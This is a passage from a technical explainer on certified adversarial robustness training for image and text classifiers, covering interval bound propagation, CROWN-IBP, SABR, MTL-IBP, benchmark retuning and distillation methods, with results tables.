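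|W₂W₁| ε and |W₂| |W₁| ε.

The first expression multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, which the second expression prevents. The two are equal for every box exactly when, for each input and output, the nonzero products of weights along the paths between them all have the same sign.

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the interval radius. In the earlier two-input example, both ReLUs stay on, and B − A equals 0.1 − 2x₂. Its true radius is 0.2. With elision, its interval radius is 0.4, so the tightness is 0.5. The interval radius is larger because IBP adds the sizes of the two paths from x₁, which have opposite signs and should cancel.

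The sign condition is very restrictive. If the combined matrix W₂W₁ has d rows and d columns and no weights or entries are zero, training can freely choose only 2d − 1 of its d² signs, or 19 out of 100 when d = 10. A randomly initialised network is far from satisfying the condition. With 500 hidden units, the expected true radius is 5.6% of the expected interval radius, and the ratio shrinks exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the gradients, lowering the extra loss from the box does not reduce tightness in a deep linear network. For ReLU networks, they measured tightness in boxes small enough that each unit stays on or off. The table gives their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT is a certified training method by Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev that uses no interval bounds, and its error rates are published figures.

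| Radius | Training method | Tightness | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 0.001 | 18.8% | – |
| | COLT | 0.009 | 21.6% | 39.3% |
| | IBP | 0.803 | 37.0% | 48.7% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial training | 0.007 | 30.7% | – |
| | COLT | 0.057 | 48.3% | 73.3% |
| | IBP | 0.977 | 57.8% | 69.0% |

IBP made its own bound almost exact at 8/255, but it had the highest standard error at both radii. This trade-off was not worthwhile at 2/255, where COLT had a much lower verified error with a tightness below 0.01, but at 8/255 IBP had the lower verified error. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, IBP's strong regularisation raised verified error at radii up to 0.005 and lowered it at radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above. This fits the DeepMind results on CIFAR-10, where Wong and colleagues' method did better at 2/255 and IBP did better at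 8/255. It also complicates Zhang and colleagues' conjecture, because IBP regularises heavily too.

The analysis also helps explain why larger networks did so well in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. Widening a network reduces its initial tightness much less than deepening it does. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the share of training images that could be certified was highest at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network kept raising that share, though by less each time.

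### What interval analysis can and cannot certify

The accuracy that IBP gives up could reflect a limit of interval analysis itself. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves such a limit for three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other, and intervals of radius 1 around them just touch. No feed-forward ReLU network lets interval analysis prove all three classifications for every radius below 1, yet a network with one hidden layer can correctly classify every point in those intervals.

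Suppose a network did allow all these proofs. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two different inputs on a line, interval analysis of some smaller interval strictly between them gives a range that includes that output. The range for some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) would therefore include 0, and the proof for that interval would fail.

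This result rules out one network that works for all radii up to the limit, but an earlier theorem guarantees that a network exists for a fixed radius such as 0.99. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the set. For the three points, f(x) = 1 − |x| has the right signs and stays at least 0.01 away from zero at radius 0.99, so any δ below 0.01 gives a network that interval analysis can certify. The theorems are compatible because a radius closer to 1 requires a smaller δ, and hence possibly a different network.

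The choice of network matters because interval bounds depend on a network's weights as well as the function it computes. Baader and colleagues give two networks for the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. For inputs in [0, 1], interval analysis gives the correct range [0, 1] for one and [0, 1.5] for the other. Their theorem implies that any accurate classifier has an equally accurate counterpart that IBP can certify almost as well as an exact verifier certifies the original. But the theorem doesn't limit the counterpart's size or provide a way to train it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to other activation functions and shows that no efficient general construction exists.

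Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit that applies at a single radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. In their setup, points sit two units apart with labels alternating between 1 and −1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. For any radius α up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove such a network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At α = 0.1, it fails with 25 points, even though wide gaps separate the intervals.

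Tighter relaxations also have limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by some finite ReLU network for which IBP gives exact bounds. With tighter relaxations, the same is true of the convex ones. But even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y), the larger of two inputs.

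### Does better optimisation remove the paradox?

If tight relaxations train worse networks because their losses have jumps and bad local optima, smoothing the loss should help. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each set of weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. They prove that, for losses that don't grow too fast, the average is continuous and infinitely differentiable, and that its local optima are less sharp. The smoothing has to be strong enough to remove the bad optima without flattening the good ones.

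The researchers first estimated the smoothed gradient without differentiating the bound. They compared the loss after adding random changes to the weights with the loss after subtracting the same changes from the original weights. The table gives the verified errors for a small convolutional network, all computed with an exact verifier. The ordinary results therefore also confirm that the paradox does not come only from checking each network with its own training bound.

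| Test and radius | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 8.77% | 9.96% | 12.98% | 8.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 22.77% | 33.31% | 26.00% | 25.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.31% | 63.28% | 65.91% | 61.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.28% | 77.03% | 78.25% | 77.81% |

With smoothing, CROWN beat IBP in every test, as the optimisation account predicts. But part of the reversal came from IBP getting three to four points worse, and CROWN led by less than half a point at the two larger radii. Ordinary IBP still had the lowest verified error at those radii. Balauca and colleagues attribute this to short training runs and crude gradient estimates, which cover only a small part of the space of possible weight changes.

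A version that needs less computation averages ordinary gradients at two randomly altered copies of the weights. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN reached a verified error of 45.09% with this method, compared with 54.64% for IBP. CROWN without smoothing had already reached 46.84%, so most of the advantage on this network came from the tighter bound rather than smoothing. The paradox thus occurs mainly at large radii, where the smoothing experiments have not removed it. Balauca and colleagues also could not apply CROWN to the seven-layer networks behind the best published results, because the bound took too much computation. They also say it is unknown whether discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes.

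*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP as the method of choice for training because it is easier to optimise, while exact verifiers use tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

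## CROWN-IBP and later methods that build on interval bounds

Interval bounds are very loose at the start of IBP training, before the weights have adapted, but tight by the end. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed CROWN-IBP, which tightens the bound early in training with a linear relaxation and then usually returns to plain IBP.

Each CROWN-IBP training step begins with an ordinary IBP pass from the pixels to the outputs, which bounds every unit. A second pass then runs backward, starting from the difference between a wrong class's logit and the true class's, written as a linear function of the last hidden layer, as in elision. To bound this difference from above, the pass replaces each ReLU with its linear upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its linear lower bound if it is negative. The interval limits from the first pass determine these linear bounds. Substituting the affine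 layer below gives a linear function of the previous hidden layer, and the process repeats until only pixels remain. Setting each pixel to its highest value if its coefficient is positive and its lowest if it is negative then gives the maximum over the box.

The two-input network from the worked example shows the gain when ε rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The input to the first ReLU, x₁ − x₂, now ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, and the input to the second, x₁ + x₂, from 0.6 to 1.4. IBP with elision bounds B − A = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1 by 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.1, so it cannot certify the input. In the backward pass, the upper line 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15 replaces h₁, while h₂ is always on and equals x₁ + x₂. This gives

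B − A ≤ 0.25 − 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂,

which is at most −0.2 in the box, so the input is certified. The true maximum is −0.3.

Training uses a weighted average of the two bounds,

(1 − β) × interval bound + β × linear bound,

inside the cross-entropy loss. Both are valid upper bounds, so their average is valid too. β normally falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises, and the rest of training is plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where linear relaxations had beaten IBP, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout.

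### Cost and stability

The full CROWN method runs a separate backward pass for every hidden unit, because it needs linear bounds on the hidden layers as well as the outputs. CROWN-IBP takes its hidden-layer bounds from the interval pass and runs backward only from the outputs. For a network with L layers of n units each, full CROWN takes roughly Ln times as long as a forward pass, while CROWN-IBP's backward pass takes about k times as long, where k is the number of classes. With ten classes and thousands of hidden units, full CROWN takes hundreds of times as long as CROWN-IBP's backward pass.

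CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to train as IBP. The extra time is limited partly because CROWN-IBP uses the linear bound only while ε is rising. The large CIFAR-10 network took about 25 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 11 for IBP. On one MNIST network, Eric Wong and colleagues' method took more than 150 times as long as IBP.

Starting with tighter bounds helps because very loose bounds produce a large robust loss that does little to guide the optimiser towards weights that would tighten them. Zhang and colleagues tracked the gap between the linear and interval bounds on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. The linear bound was much tighter when ε began to rise, but the gap was close to zero by the end of the schedule. By then the network has adapted to interval bounds, so switching to them loosens the bounds very little.

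To test stability, they trained 18 architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, all small enough for a single graphics card. CROWN-IBP had lower best, median and worst verified errors than IBP in nearly every setting, with the largest differences in the worst cases. Among the ten small MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, with κ falling from 1 to 0, the median error was 18.75% for IBP and 18.20% for CROWN-IBP, while the worst was 35.3% for IBP and 24.80% for CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with κ ending at 1/2, one medium-sized IBP network had a verified error of 97.93%, compared with 76.66% for the worst comparable CROWN-IBP network. IBP was also more sensitive to short ε schedules, especially without the ordinary loss term.

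### Verified errors with CROWN-IBP

The next table gives verified errors for the large DeepMind architecture. The rerun and CROWN-IBP columns show the best of three κ schedules.

| Test and radius | IBP, published | IBP, rerun | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.75% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.75% | 4.13% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.80% | 12.06% |
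| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | – | 78.12% | 76.80% |

At 8/255, the rerun is the fairer baseline because the published network was trained with the extra PGD loss. CROWN-IBP's verified error was almost four points lower than the rerun's, and its standard error was also lower, at 54.02% compared with 58.43%.

The ten-point improvement at 2/255 overstates the benefit of the training method, because the IBP figures come from the interval bound and the CROWN-IBP figure comes from the tighter linear bound. An exact verifier had already lowered the published IBP network's verified error to 49.98%, though it might have lowered CROWN-IBP's too. CROWN-IBP's verified error was only 0.08 percentage points below the 46.11% that Wong and colleagues had published, but its error on unperturbed images was three points lower.

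### Many classes and short schedules

CROWN-IBP's backward pass takes more computation as the number of classes grows, which is a problem for datasets such as TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. In 2020 Kaidi Xu and colleagues introduced loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's final output and bounds that single number instead of a separate logit difference for each class. According to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), this divides the asymptotic complexity by the number of classes, and the original CROWN-IBP could not scale to TinyImageNet without it. However, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, left loss fusion out on CIFAR-10 because CROWN-IBP generally performed better without it.

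In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues tried to shorten the long training schedules. Standard initial weights make the interval radii grow rapidly from layer to layer. In the earlier example of a unit with 100 incoming weights, cutting their size from 0.1 to 0.01 would stop the growth. Shi and colleagues chose initial weights that keep the growth of the intervals constant across layers. They also added a penalty to control how many ReLUs are on or off. Finally, they placed batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using statistics from the current batch, before every ReLU.

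These changes improved the results and shortened the period over which ε has to rise, which had previously taken hundreds of epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues' version of IBP reached a verified error of 65.03%, lower than CROWN-IBP's 66.94%, though with a different seven-layer architecture. Later IBP-based methods adopted both the changes and the architecture.

### Training without a strict upper bound

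All the methods above minimise a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, which lowers their standard accuracy. Later methods train with a loss that may be lower than the true worst case, and robustness is proved only after training, with a verifier.

In *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* (2023), Mark Müller and colleagues introduced SABR. It uses PGD to find a high-loss image inside the permitted box, then places a smaller box around that image, with a radius that is a fraction τ of ε. If needed, it shifts the smaller box to keep it inside the original one. It then propagates only the smaller box through the network. SABR reduces to IBP when τ = 1 and to adversarial training when τ = 0. A smaller box tightens the interval bounds, which reduces the pressure on the weights to avoid cancellation. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals after every ReLU.

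MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024) by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues, averages two losses instead:

α × IBP loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Robert Stanforth, who co-wrote the original IBP paper, also co-wrote this one. They call a loss expressive if a single parameter can move it continuously from the adversarial loss up to the IBP loss. SABR's loss is also expressive. A closely related method, CC-IBP, averages the logit differences before computing the loss.

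In the two-input network at ε = 0.2, PGD starting from the original image would reach (0.6, 0.2), where B − A has its true maximum of −0.3. With τ = 0.5, SABR's small box covers x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4, and its bound is −0.1, compared with 0.1 for IBP on the full box. MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 would average the losses at 0.1 and −0.3, giving 0.65, while the true worst-case loss is 0.55. Both methods overestimate the worst case here only because PGD found the worst point. On a real network, PGD may miss it, and the training loss may then be lower than the true worst-case loss.

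Networks trained this way need stronger verifiers because their weights have adapted less to the interval bound over the full box. The usual choice is branch and bound, which starts by computing a linear relaxation. If the result is inconclusive, it splits an undecided ReLU into its on and off cases and bounds each separately. It repeats this until it finds a counterexample, runs out of time, or finds a proof, which gives as strict a guarantee as before.

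The choice of verifier matters more at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations and checked them with CROWN alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verified error was 53.7% for SABR and 49.9% for MTL-IBP, both worse than the 46.8% for IBP. The published figures, which used branch and bound, are 37.16% for SABR and 36.76% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the CROWN and branch-and-bound results differed by less than one point for SABR and about three for MTL-IBP.

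These proofs take a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,585 hours verifying the SABR networks. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing which settings performed best.

Training can also move too far away from IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that on TinyImageNet, reducing the weight of the IBP loss from 0.05 to 0.0005 kept improving standard accuracy. Verified error fell at first, then rose sharply as the networks became too hard to verify.

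### How much progress survives equal tuning

Papers on certified training usually compare a new, carefully tuned method with published figures for older ones, even when the verifiers and time limits differ. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove these differences. They retrained the main methods in one code base with the same seven-layer architecture and verifier, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and tuned every method systematically.

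Kaulen and colleagues objected that a comparison using one setting per method still depends on how the researchers weigh standard error against verified error. For each method and benchmark, they ran an automated search of 300 trials to find the Pareto front, the settings at which neither error can fall without the other rising. The table gives verified errors from the literature, from CTBENCH and from this 2026 search. For the search, it uses the better of the two settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for each method.

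| Test and radius | Method | Literature | CTBENCH | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 6.90% | 6.20% | 6.00% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 7.02% | 6.10% | 6.75% |
| | SABR | 6.60% | 6.32% | 6.45% |
| | MTL-IBP | 6.38% | 6.10% | 6.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 47.15% | 44.01% | 44.01% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.03% | 42.89% | 39.06% |
| | SABR | 37.16% | 36.39% | 35.56% |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.76% | 35.59% | 35.46% |
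| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 65.03% | 64.72% | 64.65% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 66.62% | 67.41% | 65.59% |
| | SABR | 64.87% | 64.66% | 65.04% |
| | MTL-IBP | 64.56% | 64.59% | 64.73% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 82.13% | 80.18% | 78.40% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 82.07% | 77.86% | 77.80% |
| | SABR | 79.54% | 79.04% | 71.14% |
| | MTL-IBP | 73.91% | 72.27% | 69.33% |

MTL-IBP still clearly beat IBP at small radii in the 2026 search. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its lead shrank from 10.4 points in the literature to 8.6 in the search, and on TinyImageNet it grew from 8.2 to 9.1. At the larger radii, its lead in verified error had been only about half a point in the literature, and it disappeared in the search. IBP was slightly ahead on both MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though by less than the variation between repeated training runs. At 8/255, MTL-IBP still did better on unaltered images, with a standard error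 of 45.8% compared with 49.0% for IBP.

Retuning helped CROWN-IBP most at 2/255, where its verified error fell seven points below the published figure. The search also supported Zhang and colleagues' choice of β, since high final values worked best at 2/255 and values near zero were essential at 8/255. Gradually reducing κ, which later work had stopped doing, mattered for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

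The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues found 452 test images that none of six methods could certify. There would have been almost none if the failures had been independent. Better verifiers would not help much at the larger radii. For the CTBENCH MTL-IBP network at 8/255, only 0.6% of test images were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

All of these figures are probably too optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability. When they instead tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, test results were worse for every method at 2/255 and for almost every method at 8/255. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer images.

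### Results in 2026

Two papers from 2026 improve on these losses through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student, and it is accurate but nearly impossible to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that brings the student's last hidden layer closer to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP with one that trains the student's class probabilities on attacked images to match the teacher's on the original images.

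The table compares them with the best retuned older method. At 8/255, it also includes SortNet, which uses no ReLUs and limits how fast its outputs can change with its inputs. For downscaled ImageNet, the older methods are CC-IBP and Gowal and colleagues' original network.

| Test and radius | Method | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 20.79% | 34.92% |
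| | CC-Dist | 18.41% | 35.57% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 20.13% | 35.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 46.31% | 64.16% |
| | CC-Dist | 44.82% | 64.95% |
| | IBP, retuned | 49.02% | 64.65% |
| | SortNet | 45.16% | 59.61% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 59.94% | 71.81% |
| | CC-Dist | 56.14% | 72.39% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 60.25% | 69.33% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 71.38% | 85.88% |
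| | CC-IBP | 73.59% | 86.44% |
| | IBP, original | 84.04% | 93.87% |

AD-CERT has the lowest verified error of the ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, but it leads the retuned older methods by only about half a point, roughly the largest variation Kaulen and colleagues saw between training runs. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP is about 2.5 points ahead of AD-CERT. Distillation more clearly improves standard error. CC-Dist's standard error is about two points lower than retuned MTL-IBP's on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and four points lower on TinyImageNet.

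The comparison between the two distillation methods also depends on tuning. When the AD-CERT researchers trained both in the CTBENCH library, AD-CERT's verified error at 2/255 was 5.4 points lower. But they trained CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist's verified error was 40.20%, compared with 35.40% in the CC-Dist paper. Identical settings therefore don't mean both methods were tuned equally well, and the researchers acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap.

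On downscaled ImageNet, the share of images proved robust has risen from about 6% to 14% since the original IBP network, and standard error has fallen by almost 13 points. The latest network still misclassifies 71% of unaltered images, compared with about 60% for its adversarially trained teacher. Neither CTBENCH nor the 2026 search covered this dataset, so nobody has checked how much of the latest gain would remain if the methods were tuned equally.

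### Symbol substitutions in text

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Po-Sen Huang and colleagues at DeepMind applied interval bounds to text instead of images, training classifiers to withstand synonym replacements and character changes. They enclosed the vectors for all permitted substitutions in a simplex and propagated intervals from it, which gave guarantees without checking every combination of substitutions.
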